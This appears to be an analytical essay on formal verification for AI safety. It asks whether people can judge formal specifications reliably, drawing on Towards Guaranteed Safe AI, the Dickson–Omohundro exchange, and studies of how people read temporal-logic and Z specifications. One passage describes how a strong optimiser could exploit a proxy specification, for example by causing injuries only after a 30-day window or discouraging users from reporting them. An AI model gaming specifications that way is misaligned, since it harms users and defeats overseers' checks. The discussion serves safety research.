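People can spend a lot of time judging a specification if many programs will use it. *It's the Specification, Stupid!* proposes a set of "big" specifications for common parts of computer systems, including instruction sets, cryptographic libraries, operating systems and databases. It estimates that a coordinated effort of 100 to 120 person-years could produce a core set of eight to ten that fit together, which is 10 to 15 person-years per specification. If one took 12 person-years and served 1,000 programs, each program's share would be less than three working days.

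The estimate covers developing the specifications and is based on the writers' experience with large verification projects, but the same calculation applies to judging them. Dalrymple and colleagues expect a similar reduction in effort for AI safety. Developers presumably have to repeat a thorough set of tests for every new AI system, but they could reuse a satisfactory specification with much less effort.

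Reuse also spreads mistakes. If the shared specification has a loophole, all 1,000 programs may have the same weakness, and an attacker who finds it in one program can exploit it in the others. The specification is therefore worth auditing very carefully, but reuse doesn't make the audit easier.

The most reusable specifications describe infrastructure. A hospital may share a database specification with thousands of other organisations, but its rules about who may see which records are partly its own, and it has to judge them again when they change. A tool from SRI, an American research institute, could reduce this repeated work. It generates formal models from standards documents and traces how a proposed change would affect an implementation. If the tool confirms that the implementation would still be correct, people can concentrate on whether they want the change.

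### Cautious properties and partial properties

A specification can be safe without describing everything people would accept. For example, a factory robot might be required to stop whenever anything enters its room. People can judge this rule without defining "person" or "dangerous movement". The robot will also stop for a cat or a falling box, which makes it less efficient but not less safe. Dalrymple and colleagues call a property like this "conservative" if it is sufficient for safety but not necessary. The set of behaviors the specification allows, S, is then well inside the set people would accept, A, so a judge doesn't need to know exactly where A ends.

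Conservative specifications make a system less useful, and the loss grows with the breadth of the task. Dalrymple and colleagues mention one conservative property that would require an AI to have no incentive to influence any part of the outside world. A judge might approve it fairly readily if its terms were clear, but most people want AI systems because of their effects on the world. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that such properties bring their own challenges.

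A partial property rules out one kind of harm and doesn't address others. For example, hardware for running AI might work only in certain places, stop after a fixed time or have a remote off switch. Dalrymple and colleagues include these among the tasks they think need no complex specification. Someone judging the off switch specification has to check that it describes the switch people want and that "off" covers, say, backup power, but doesn't have to decide whether everything the hardware may do is acceptable. The specification has many loopholes in the full sense, but that does no harm unless someone mistakes it for a complete account of safety.

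A specification can also be easier to judge if it covers a whole system rather than its parts. Nobody has a satisfactory formal definition of which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, so it is hard to specify what a car's vision software must do. It is easier to require the car not to hit anyone. The proof then has to connect what the cameras record with where people are, and anyone judging the specification has to assess the assumptions behind that connection.

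### Joining the proofs together

A complete computer system has several layers, each with its own specification. *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope*, an essay on trustworthy AI, describes four such specifications. One states what the application should do. The others give the meaning of the programming language, the processor's machine language and the language in which engineers describe the hardware. The specifications of the programming language and machine language can be far longer than the application's. A limited but important program may have a one-page specification, while the definition of the language it uses fills a book.

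If engineers prove each layer separately, a judge has to compare the specifications of all the layers. Suppose a program has a list of 100 items and tries to read the 101st. The application's proof may assume that this returns a safe default value, while the compiler's proof may treat the read as undefined, which lets the compiled program do anything, even skip a safety check. The complete system can then fail even though both proofs are valid.

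An end-to-end proof joins the layers into one theorem. Let H be the behaviours of the hardware design running the compiled program, M those that the machine language allows, L those that the programming language allows and S those that the application's specification allows. The layers together establish

H ⊆ M ⊆ L ⊆ S,

and therefore H ⊆ S. The sets M and L don't appear in the conclusion. If L were a poor description of the C language, the theorem would still hold, because L served only as a step in the proof. The mismatch over the 101st item would make the joined proof fail, since the compiler's version of L allows behaviours that the application's version forbids.

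People then have to judge only the top and bottom specifications and can ignore the language definitions in the middle. Examples from the writer's own projects are a lightbulb controlled over the internet, with one proof covering all its digital parts, and a garage-door opener that only the holder of a certain private key can operate. According to the essay, though, errors in the middle definitions may still matter for anything the top theorem doesn't track, such as speed.

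This reduces what people have to judge, and the reduction becomes more valuable as systems gain layers. But people still have to judge the top specification, which is as hard as it was before. For example, the garage-door theorem doesn't help an owner whose key has been copied. They also still have to judge the bottom specification, which includes the world model for an AI that acts in the world.

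### From one property to everything people want

Dalrymple and colleagues rank safety specifications on eight levels by how much safety each kind would provide if it succeeded. The levels also differ in what someone would need to know to judge a specification.

| Level | Kind of specification | What a judge must know |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | There is nothing to judge |
| 1 | A group of people rate the system's safety by intuition | Whether their ratings are reliable |
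| 2 | Ordinary language, interpreted by an AI that nobody can inspect | What the AI takes the words to mean |
| 3 | Hand-written formal statements of limited properties | What each term means and what the property leaves out |
| 4 | Formal logic, with neural networks standing for some human concepts | Whether each network recognises its concept in unusual cases |
| 5 | Parts written by AI, all audited by people, then combined | What each part means and what the combination omits |
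| 6 | Hand-written formal statements of comprehensive properties | The whole field that the property covers |
| 7 | Everything people might want, in every context | What everyone wants, including in situations nobody has met |

A level 2specification such as "Never hurt anyone" can be the easiest to read, but the reader can't tell how the AI will apply it. Level 3 specifications replace this uncertainty with exact definitions, but they cover much less. Most of the examples that support the fourth premise, including addition and the off switch, are on level 3.

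Some of the uncertainty returns at Level 4. A household robot's specification might say that its arm never comes within half a metre of a person. The logic takes one line, and any engineer could approve it. But if a neural network decides what counts as a person, the meaning of that line depends on the network's output. The judge needs to know whether the network recognises a child under a blanket, and can't learn that from reading the specification.

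At level 5, people can understand every part, but someone still has to consider the parts together, because a set of sound rules can leave out a necessary one. At level 6, people have to write a comprehensive specification themselves. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a "rulebook" for self-driving cars that gives some rules priority over others. To judge it, a person would need to know the traffic laws and decide, for instance, when a car may cross a solid line to avoid a cyclist. The proposal includes a smaller core specification for situations the designers didn't plan for, which people could judge more easily.

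At level 7, no judge could have the necessary knowledge, because many people have not decided what they want. A specification at that level would be much more valuable than an off switch, but the fourth premise gives no reason to believe that anyone could recognise a correct one.

Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that attempts to specify correct behaviour face fundamental limits as well as practical ones. Part of the argument is that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, meaning they are among the hardest problems in NP. That result alone doesn't rule out easy judging, because every "yes" answer to a problem in NP has a certificate that is quick to check, and someone who has the certificate might avoid the hard search. But nobody knows what such a certificate would contain when the question is whether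 a specification matches intent.

### A synthesizer and an assistant

Two of the examples in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* show how quickly the judge's task grows. One is a machine that makes DNA to order but provably cannot make certain pathogens. Its specification could be:

for every request x, if x matches a sequence on list L, the machine does not make x.

A judge has to know which sequences belong on the list L and how close a match must be. These are serious but limited questions for biologists, and many manufacturers could share the answers. The proof also needs a model of the machine, to ensure that a refusal in the software prevents production, but not a model of how diseases affect people. If scientists discover a new pathogen, the theorem will still be true, but the list will be out of date.

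The paper's other synthesizer is more ambitious, because it must reject any sequence that could harm health and accept those that could benefit people. Anyone judging its specification needs to know whether the world model predicts harm correctly, even for sequences nobody has studied. Vaccine research may use part of a dangerous virus, so one sequence can fall under both halves of the specification. Someone must then make a value judgment about how much risk the benefit justifies.

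The other example is an assistant that never gives harmful advice. Advice to take an aspirin may help one person and injure another who has an ulcer. Whether advice is harmful depends on the listener, what they do with it and what would have happened otherwise. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a robust specification would therefore need a very detailed world model. They consider an easier requirement, that the assistant never give advice it "believes" to be harmful. But verifying this requires a reliable way to extract the assistant's beliefs, which is difficult when nobody understands its internal workings. Those beliefs might also be wrong.

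The length of a specification is a poor guide to how hard it is to judge when most of its meaning depends on a single word. "No harmful advice" is much harder to judge than a long list of DNA sequences because it depends on the word "harmful".

### What counts as harm

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that "harm" is a vague predicate, because people disagree about whether someone has been harmed in borderline cases. They note similar problems with requiring that an AI never lie or always follow instructions.

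In an appendix they sketch a formal definition based on causal models, which describe how changing one thing changes another. Every outcome o receives a utility u(o) between 0 and 1. The model also contains a default utility d, which represents what is normal in the situation. An action x that leads to outcome o causes harm if some alternative x′ would have led to an outcome o′ instead, and

u(o) < d and u(o) < u(o′).

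Suppose a patient describes a rash and an assistant recommends waiting a week, which leads to a long illness with a utility of 0.5. If the assistant had recommended seeing a doctor, the patient would have recovered quickly, with a utility of 0.9. The advice was harmful if the default utility is 0.7 but not if it is 0.4, although the patient is just as ill in both cases. The default might represent what happens to patients without an assistant or what a competent doctor would achieve, and the formula doesn't specify which.

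A programmer could check in minutes that software applies this definition correctly. But to judge the resulting specification, people would have to decide whether to accept the defaults, the utilities and the causal model for every kind of advice the assistant gives. Dalrymple and colleagues combine several outcomes into one, which is mathematically harmless, but somebody then has to assign a single number to advice that benefits a patient and harms the patient's family. Dalrymple and colleagues present the definition as a starting point and concede that applying it in a complex world model is, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

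Designers often avoid such difficulties by choosing a proxy that usually accompanies harm and is easier to measure. For example, an assistant's specification might limit how many users report an injury within 30 days. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy can match people's judgments well in normal situations but fail once a system optimises for it. A strong optimiser could find advice that causes injuries only after 30 days, or discourage users from reporting them. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification for a capable system may have to be highly accurate. A judge who sees that a proxy works well in ordinary cases therefore has only weak evidence that the specification is good, because the system may create unusual cases.

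One way to try to limit the pressure to exploit loopholes in a specification is to require that the system be able to satisfy it completely. A system told to keep risk below a fixed bound can stop once it gets there, whereas one told to minimise risk never can. This helps with the safety property itself, but if the system also searches for the cheapest or fastest acceptable plan, that search can still lead it into a loophole.

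Another way to avoid defining harm by hand is to learn people's preferences from data. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that most kinds of data, even in unlimited amounts, fit several different sets of preferences, and that the results can depend heavily on assumptions about how people behave. They also note that the learned model is typically uninterpretable, so a judge has nothing meaningful to read.

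Their general reply to these difficulties is that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal specification, or at least a formal statement of what the AI should optimise. This is a fair comparison, since a developer who trains an assistant on human ratings has also adopted a definition of good behaviour, and one that nobody can easily inspect. But it doesn't support the fourth premise, because if every approach needs a good specification of harm, a bad one is a risk for all of them.

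### Whether the world model is right

Dalrymple and colleagues also rank world models from level 0 to level 5. The lower levels include simulators that nobody can inspect. Level 3 consists of causal models that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 of models proved to follow from the laws of physics. Level 5 uses no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. A sorting program can meet that standard because its answer doesn't depend on anything outside the computer, so someone judging its specification doesn't need to assess a world model.

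An AI that acts in the world rarely allows this. Even perfect physics would not tell a judge whether a molecule is toxic, they note, because the answer also depends on facts about human cells. A proof can take some error into account. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system proved safe in the model over n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

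(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Over 1,000 steps, this gives 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only about 37% if ε is one in 1,000. The calculation is trivial, but justifying ε requires evidence about the world.

People can make a world model easier to judge by making it cautious. A traffic model can allow every speed and direction that another car could physically manage, instead of predicting what its driver will do. The proof must then cover all these possibilities, but the judge only needs to confirm that real drivers stay within those limits. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach for human behaviour, because an accurate and readable model of a person may not be possible. A cautious model has the same drawback as a cautious specification. If other cars may do anything physically possible, a self-driving car may have no provably safe way to leave its parking space.

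Mistakes also matter less when people can discover them in time. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring a system for signs that its world model is wrong and handing control to a trustworthy backup if any appear. A car can't switch itself off on a motorway, for example, so the backup has to bring it to a safe stop. They also suggest approving systems for a limited period, so that the model doesn't have to describe as much of the future.

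Proponents of world models give three answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee is only as strong as the model is reliable. Second, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because people can then question them. Third, an AI capable of carrying out complicated dangerous plans must operate in a world predictable enough to model. This is less convincing as support for human judgment, because the AI might predict the world very well using a model that people can't read.

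### Dickson's objections and Omohundro's answers

In August 2024, Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that formal verification would not soon provide strong guarantees against the AI threats that people worry about most. One objection concerns the ambitious proposal for a DNA synthesizer that makes only sequences proven safe. Proving a sequence safe would require people to specify fully what counts as harm and predict what the sequence would do in a human body. In 2022, researchers simulated a single minimal cell for 20 minutes of its life, whereas a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells.

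Dickson thought misinformation was even harder to specify. Someone may use an assistant's answer in a private email or a political speech, and the developer can't know in advance whose beliefs it will affect. A genuine photograph can also mislead people out of context, so a specification that only forbids false statements would not be enough.

Omohundro answered in the comments that he wanted something much simpler for DNA. A synthesizer could refuse any sequence without a digital signature from an authority that had approved it. Secure hardware would enforce the rule and erase its own keys if anyone tampered with it. The specification would be that the machine makes only signed sequences, with no definition of harm, so a judge could assess it without knowing any biology. The authority's experts would have to decide which sequences are harmful, and they could still make mistakes that no proof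 would reveal.

Omohundro denied that formal methods could "magically" supply the rules for any safety property someone might want. He argued that if a system does guarantee a property, there is a proof of it, and making the proof explicit has many benefits. He thought that when people can't tell what is safe, they should be very conservative and leave the burden of proof with the system's creator.

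Another commenter on Dickson's post complained that it attacked a broader proposal than Dalrymple and colleagues had made, since they had written about synthesizers that cannot make "certain pathogens". *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* supports both readings, because it describes both the narrow machine and the ambitious one. Omohundro's paper with Tegmark was also more ambitious. It said that anyone who wants an AGI that never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons must impose those requirements and run only versions that provably obey them. Omohundro's answers to Dickson are persuasive about signed sequences, but they don't show how people would judge a specification of lying.

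Other participants raised cases where the hard part is choosing what to model. In March 2024 a container ship lost power and destroyed the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, and Omohundro had cited the accident as an example of flawed safety engineering. A commenter asked how anyone could have proved that the ship would keep its power. A model based on fundamental physics would be impossibly large, while a proof from a circuit diagram would be trivial because power sources in circuit diagrams never fail. Omohundro replied that engineers can't prevent every physical failure but can put accurate bounds on the probability and design systems that limit the damage. This is sensible, but someone judging the specification still has to decide which failures the bound should include.

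A third commenter said that protecting a program is different from proving that it is no threat to anything else. To protect it, engineers describe what it should do and prove that nothing can make it do otherwise. To prove it harmless, they would need a specification that describes how the rest of the world can break, because they would have to rule out cases such as a series of ordinary requests that happens to trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database.

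The exchange about bridges came closest to the problem of judging a specification. Omohundro pointed out that engineers have precise rules for building safe bridges, and that people could encode these in Lean and prove that an AI's design follows them. A participant replied that the rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could follow every rule and exploit whatever the rules leave out. Omohundro agreed that current practice would probably not withstand a powerful adversary, and proposed proofs that cover every action open to a specified class of adversaries. A judge would then have to decide whether that class is wide enough. It is much easier to list what an attacker can send over a network than what an attacker can do to a bridge with a lorry, a forged inspection report and a year to prepare.

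## How well people find errors in formal specifications

To test the fourth premise directly, researchers would give people three tasks based on the same intent: judging a formal specification, judging a program without seeing any specification, and writing a specification. They would record people's errors and how long each task took. If people judged specifications faster than they did the other two tasks, with no more errors, the premise would have good support for that kind of system.

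Suppose one of the systems books meeting rooms. The researchers would first agree with the room users on which behaviours are acceptable, such as whether one meeting may start at the minute another ends. They would then prepare a faithful specification, several flawed ones, including one that doesn't free the room when somebody cancels, and a set of programs with the same flaws. Each participant would do the three tasks in random order, each on a different system, because someone who has just written a booking specification will find the next one easier to judge.

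Comparing the difficulty of the two tasks requires measuring both time and errors. Suppose people judge a specification in 10 minutes but miss 40% of the flaws, while writing one takes an hour and leaves flaws in 20% of cases. These figures don't show which task is easier. Researchers would also need to know whether judges can reduce their error rate to 20%, and how long that takes.

Several research groups have run parts of this experiment.

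### Judging whether a robot will win

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested the judging task on its own. They recruited 62 adults, some from the general public and some from research groups in formal methods. Each participant judged 30 specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid, in which the blue team must bring a flag home while avoiding red players that never move. The specifications were in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about how quantities change over time. For each specification, participants decided whether every plan it allowed would win, some allowed plan could lose, or no plan could meet it.

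A specification for a simpler game shows what the task involves. A robot wins if it reaches a goal within 30 steps and never comes within one space of a red player. The specification is

F[0,30](at the goal) and G[0,20](more than one space from every red player),

where F means "at some step in this range" and G means "at every step in this range". Both halves look right, but a robot that brushes past a red player at step 22 and reaches the goal at step 25 satisfies the specification and loses the game.

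In the notation for specifications and intent, A is the set of winning plans and S is the set of allowed plans. Participants had to decide whether S was non-empty and lay inside A. The rules of the game define A exactly, so every question had a right answer. This made the task easier than most real judging, because participants didn't have to work out what they wanted.

Participants were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. On average, guessing evenly among the three answers would score 33%, and answering "valid" every time would score 50%, because half of the specifications were valid. The comparison is slightly unfair to the participants, because they got no credit for recognizing a bad specification if they chose the wrong reason.

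Participants mostly made the more dangerous error, which was to accept a flawed specification. They were right more often than not about valid specifications, but wrong more often than not about ones that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Finding such a plan shows only that S and A overlap, which would be true of almost any flawed specification.

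Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as decision trees and some as indented English text. They tended to prefer the English, but the format made no significant difference to how often they were right, so unfamiliar symbols don't explain the low scores. Knowledge of formal methods helped a little. The 13 participants who called themselves familiar with the subject were very confident, but about equally so whether they were right or wrong, so their confidence would be little help in deciding which specifications needed a second look.

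The 45% figure may not apply to professional work, because the game was new to everyone, the training was short, and a wrong answer cost a participant only 67 cents. Experts in formal methods also rarely check specifications by hand in this way, so those in the study may have lacked practice. On the other hand, the specifications had at most 49 symbols, and a real robot's specification would need far more.

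Siu and colleagues also checked how often researchers had tested the belief that people can interpret such specifications. They found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim about temporal logic. None reported an experiment in which anyone other than the paper's authors tried to interpret the specifications.

### Making people show their work

In a follow-up, *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve people's judgment by making them work through examples. They used the simpler game, with a goal to reach in 30 steps. Participants judged ten specifications of 43 to 97 symbols, choosing between two answers each time, so guessing would score 50%.

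One group only judged whether each specification was valid. A second group first had to draw paths for the robot that satisfied the specification. They needed three winning paths to call it valid, or one losing path to call it invalid. A third group had the same task, but software rejected any path that broke the specification.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Judging only | 62% | 20 minutes |
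| Drawing paths | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing paths, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

These figures leave out eight people who had stopped trying. All three groups did better than guessing, but the small differences in accuracy between them could be due to chance. Drawing paths roughly doubled the time people spent judging, a difference that was not due to chance, and improved accuracy little or not at all. With about 15 people in each group, the study was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

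In the group without feedback, 34% of the paths participants drew didn't satisfy the specification, so some participants had misread it. But when a specification was flawed, the participants who wrongly approved it were more likely than the others to have drawn paths that satisfied it, so they could draw correct paths and still overlook the loophole. The task may have encouraged this, because participants leaning towards approval had to think of three ways for the robot to win but didn't have to look for a way it could lose.

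One participant took the opposite approach and imagined that the robot was trying to get caught. If it couldn't get caught, the participant only had to check whether it could fail to reach the goal in time. This is a good method because it searches for behaviours in S that lie outside A. Hurley and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people who look for such cases professionally, like lawyers and forensic accountants, might judge specifications better than experts in formal methods.

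The bias towards approval that Siu and colleagues found did not clearly reappear. Whether a specification was valid had no significant effect on how often people judged it correctly. The bias may depend on details such as the number of possible answers, so it would be unwise to assume that people always show it.

Across all groups, participants were right 65% of the time. Suppose a machine writes 1,000 specifications, 900 of them faithful, and a reviewer judges 65% of each kind correctly. The reviewer approves 585 faithful specifications and 35 flawed ones, so an approved specification has about a 94% chance (585/620) of being faithful, compared with 90% before review. The reviewer also rejects 315 faithful specifications, which somebody then has to spend time on.

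If such judges erred independently, a majority vote of three would be right 72% of the time, and reaching 95% would take nearly 30 judges.

### Readers who know the notation

Many of the people in these two studies had never seen a formal specification. Earlier experiments used readers with some training, mostly in Z, a specification notation based on set theory. Siu and colleagues summarise a series by Rick Vinter, who tested computer scientists trained in Z and found that they often reasoned about formal statements the way people reason about everyday language. One example is matching bias, the tendency to treat a case as relevant because it contains the words of the rule. Given the rule "if the door is open, the alarm is on", a reader with this bias looks at cases where the door is open or the alarm is on. They pay less attention to cases where the alarm is off, although an open door in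 one of those would break the rule.

Vinter's participants also reasoned less formally when a specification mentioned things from the real world. This is a problem for anyone judging a specification, who has to think about real doors and burglars to know what people want from an alarm, but use only what the text states to know what the specification allows. Otherwise, a judge who knows how alarms work may supply a missing condition without noticing.

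Years of experience predicted correct interpretation better than the type of training did. Short courses helped people read specifications but didn't help them interpret them correctly. Such courses may therefore not be enough to prepare a large number of reviewers quickly.

*Formal Specification Comprehension* (2014), by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer, reports somewhat better results. Students in a course on specification and verification interpreted Z symbols correctly 89% of the time, logical implications 79% of the time and incomplete operations 63% of the time. Interpreting symbols is close to a vocabulary test. The other two tasks are closer to what judging a specification requires, and the students did worse on them despite being in the middle of the course.

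The same study found that more skilled readers were faster. Readers who took longer were significantly more accurate on larger specifications but not on small ones. This doesn't contradict Hurley and colleagues' finding that extra time brought no clear gain, because the task in their experiment forced people to take longer, whereas readers who choose to spend more time on a long specification may be more careful.

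Notation can affect how quickly people work with a specification. In *Experimental Comparison of the Comprehensibility of a UML-based Formal Specification*, Razali, Snook and colleagues gave 41 third-year and master's students two versions of formal specifications, one purely textual and one that combined text with UML diagrams, which many programmers already use. After a few hours of training, the students worked faster with the diagrams and remained accurate. Siu and colleagues found no such benefit from decision trees, but they measured correct judgments about all possible plans, whereas Razali and colleagues measured how efficiently students completed comprehension tasks.

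### A specification that experts rated "strong"

Experiments with planted or prepared questions leave out the reviewers' own motivation and expertise. Errors that survived a real review are therefore useful, but they can't show how many errors the reviewers caught.

Knowledgeable readers can miss such an error if they check a specification only against the intended result. Expert reviewers labelled "strong" a specification for finding the elements that two lists share. Its two clauses allow only shared items and forbid repeats. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the intended result contains 2 and 3, which meets both clauses. But an empty list also meets them, because neither clause requires the result to include every shared item.

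But five results meet both clauses: [2, 3], [3, 2], [2], [3] and the empty list. The last three are incomplete. The number of wrong answers grows quickly with longer lists. If two lists share ten numbers, the specification allows 1,024 selections, even ignoring order, and only one is complete.

The corrected version requires every shared item to appear. This rules out the three incomplete results but still allows both [2, 3] and [3, 2], so a user who cares about order needs to add another clause.

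Checking the expected answer against each clause tests whether the specification accepts correct behaviour, but not whether it also accepts incorrect behaviour. Siu and colleagues suspected their participants of much the same mistake, stopping at the first winning plan. The expert reviewers may have made this mistake too, but that is only a guess because nobody recorded how they reached their label.

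The shared-elements specification was one of several faulty specifications that people missed. According to Lahiri, automated measures found three specifications in the evaluation with the wrong label and two that were inconsistent because of copying and pasting, all of which the labellers had missed. Labelling examples for a research collection probably gets less care than approving a specification for a reactor, so these misses are weak evidence about reviewers who know that lives depend on the specification.

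The audit of formal mathematics found at least 14 unfaithful statements among 100, despite required human review. This gives a rough idea of how common surviving errors can be, but not what share of errors reviewers miss. Fourteen would remain whether reviewers had caught half of 28 unfaithful statements or four-fifths of 70. Measuring the miss rate would require a record of the drafts before review.

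Human review also catches errors that other checks miss. For example, the human reviewer of AuXSpec's problems found nine that nothing else caught. People are useful as judges, but they are not reliable enough to be the only safeguard.

### Reading formulas and writing them

The best evidence that judging is easier than writing comes from two studies of linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes time as a sequence of states and uses operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". One of them, *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022), began after a research talk on robot planning. The speaker's short introduction to LTL contained a mistake, and neither the speaker nor an audience with some knowledge of the logic noticed it.

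One study gave the same groups of people two kinds of translation task. In the reading task, participants put a short formula in linear temporal logic (LTL) into English. In the writing task, they put an English sentence into LTL, such as turning "x holds after one or more steps" into next(eventually(x)). In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024) used similar tasks with new groups and added a version of LTL in which time ends.

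| Group | Published | Wrong when reading | Wrong when writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 students of applied logic | 2022 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 2022 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students of applied logic | 2022 | 24% | 47% |
| 22 advanced computer science students | 2024 | 16% | 21% |
| 18 advanced computer science students | 2024 | 16% | 25% |
| 24 researchers at or near a specialist symposium | 2024 | 20% | 34% |
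| 31 beginners, before a lecture on LTL | 2024 | 48% | 66% |
| 24 beginners, after the lecture | 2024 | 39% | 63% |

The groups answered different questions, so the rows can't be compared with each other. Within each row, the error rate for writing was 1.3 to 2 times the rate for reading. This was true of both beginners and researchers, which supports the idea that reading a specification is easier than writing one.

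The true difference may be smaller than the one in the table. The formulas people read did not generally correspond to the sentences they had to formalize, so the writing questions may have been harder. People could also get credit for translating "red until green" as "red is on until green is on" without showing that they knew what "until" means in LTL. And graders marked some reasonable answers to the writing questions as wrong. In the group of 57, 18 formulas were correct for a reading of the sentence that the researchers hadn't intended. Counting those as correct lowers the error rate for writing from 47% to about 41%.

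The more serious limit is that a participant could put a formula into English perfectly without judging anything. Judging also requires comparing the result with what somebody wants. The misreading of "until" shows how an error in the reading step can spoil the comparison. Take the formula

(the pump is on) until (the tank is full).

The formula requires the tank to become full at some point and the pump to be on up to then, but it does not require the pump to stop. Five of the 11 students in the smallest group, and some in the other groups, made errors that assumed the pump had to stop. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) still uses these two readings to introduce the difficulty of LTL. A judge who misread the formula this way would approve it for a tank that must not overflow.

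Another reading error came from following a formula phrase by phrase. One formula in the finite version of the logic required that whenever a red light is on, there is a next state with the light off and then another with it on. Several people described this pattern accurately and added that the sequence needs at least three states. But each state with the light on must be followed by another such state two steps later, so a sequence in which the light comes on can never end. Sequences in this logic do end, so the formula means that the light never comes on. Seven responses missed this.

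The writing errors often produced loopholes. The most common one in the first study was to leave out "always", so that a rule meant to hold at all times applied only at one moment. In the second study, participants had to state that a red light is on exactly once, and 14 people wrote formulas of this kind:

eventually(red and next(always(not red))).

The formula requires the red light to be on at some moment and to stay off afterward. It doesn't restrict what happens before that moment, so it still holds if the light comes on, goes off, comes on again and then stays off.

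The researchers in these studies got 28% and 34% of very short formulas wrong. A judge who checks a specification by writing a second one is therefore comparing it with something that may itself be wrong, even for a single sentence.

Matching a formula with a single sequence of states was easier than either translation. In the second study, the advanced students got 2% to 3% of these questions wrong and the symposium researchers 8%. The participants in the robot studies had to judge whether every allowed plan wins, which requires reasoning about all sequences at once. This probably explains part of the difference in scores between those studies and this one, although the LTL groups had also had more training.

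Neither study reported separate times for reading and writing. If the writers took longer than the readers and still made more errors, the advantage of reading would be larger than the table shows.

### Specifications and the code that implements them

The fourth premise also compares judging a specification with inspecting the output. *Exploring the Barriers to Formal Specification* (Snook, 2001) describes an experiment on this, later published as an article, *Experimental comparison of the comprehensibility of a Z specification* (Snook and Harrison, 2004). Students answered questions about what a system did, using either a Z specification or the Java program that implemented it. The results supported the hypothesis that the specification was no harder to understand than the code.

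This result is encouraging for people who think formal specifications are unreadable. If the students knew Java better than Z, as most programmers do, understanding both about equally well even counts in Z's favour. But "no more difficult" is weaker than "easier", which the premise requires.

The materials also did little to test the main advantage of a specification, which is that it can be much shorter than the program. In the thesis, the Z text takes up about two pages and the Java program about three. A specification that is a fraction of the length of its program could save a reader much more time. The appendix includes a corrected version of the Z specification, which suggests that the original had mistakes, though they may have been only mistakes of notation.

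Before the experiment, Snook interviewed practitioners with experience of formal methods in industry. They generally didn't think software engineers had trouble understanding specifications, but they agreed that writing them was difficult, especially choosing what to leave out. Their view fits the LTL results, but it is an opinion about understanding, and a person can find a specification clear without noticing what it lacks.

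Some formal specifications are not so hard to write. Zhu and Yu had university students write algebraic specifications, which define operations by equations. For a stack, one equation states that adding an item and then removing the top item leaves the stack as it was. The students learned to write such specifications without much mathematical skill, and did not take long to write them. For small components of this kind, there is therefore less room for judging a specification to be easier than writing it.

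Newer tools try to make specifications easier for people who can't read code at all. Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026), in *FlowCheck*, let users of web applications state what they expect by selecting buttons and displays on the screen. One of their examples requires the program to update the number of items in the shopping cart every time the user clicks a button to add a charger. In their notation this is

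P(w(cartCount) | A(addCharger)) = 1,

where A is the user's action, w means that the program writes a value, and 1 means that it must always happen.

Vir and colleagues planted 30 violations of such constraints in four applications, and their software found all of them without a false alarm. The best of three language models found at most 26. The software's result is strong evidence that it checks code against constraints correctly, but it doesn't show whether users would choose the right constraints. The constraint above allows a program that sets the number of items to zero whenever someone adds a charger. A longer constraint in the same notation can rule this out by requiring the new number to be the old one plus one, but users will know they need it only if they notice what the shorter one permits.

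Greenman and colleagues compared reading a specification with writing one, and Snook compared reading a specification with reading its code. Neither measured whether people could tell a faithful specification from a flawed one. Siu, Hurley and their colleagues did measure this, but did not ask anyone to write a specification or inspect a program. The people in these experiments judged specifications poorly, but the results do not show whether they would have done any better at writing a specification or inspecting a program.

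Researchers could start to fill this gap by extending Snook's experiment. They could add a description of what a client wants, plant the same loopholes in the specification and the program, and ask a third group of students to write the specification from the description. They would also need a much longer program, because a person can still inspect three pages of Java.

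## How far tests, counterexamples and AI critics help

People who had to judge whole robot specifications unaided were often wrong, but people on a real project rarely need to do this. A tool can show them one behaviour at a time, meaning an input with a proposed result, for them to accept or reject. Judging single behaviours should be easier, because the students and researchers who worked with temporal logic made far fewer mistakes about single sequences than about whole formulas. The difficulty is then choosing which behaviours to show, because there are usually far too many to show all of them.

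### Sixteen candidates and four questions

Suppose a secretary asks for a program that removes duplicates from a list of names. The request leaves four points open. The program could keep one copy of a repeated name or delete every copy. It could treat "Al" and "al" as different names or the same name. It could sort the names or leave them in their original order, and it could drop blank entries or keep them. There are therefore 2⁴ = 16 possible specifications, and four questions are enough to choose among them.

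| Input | Proposed result | What a "yes" means | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al, Bo, Bo | Al, Bo | Keep one copy | 8 |
| Al, al | Al, al | Capital letters matter | 4 |
| Bo, Al | Al, Bo | Sort the names | 2 |
| Al, (blank) | Al | Drop blank entries | 1 |

Each question divides the remaining candidates in half, so a "no" leaves as many as a "yes". The secretary has to answer more questions if they are badly chosen, and might have to answer 15 if each one could eliminate only one candidate.

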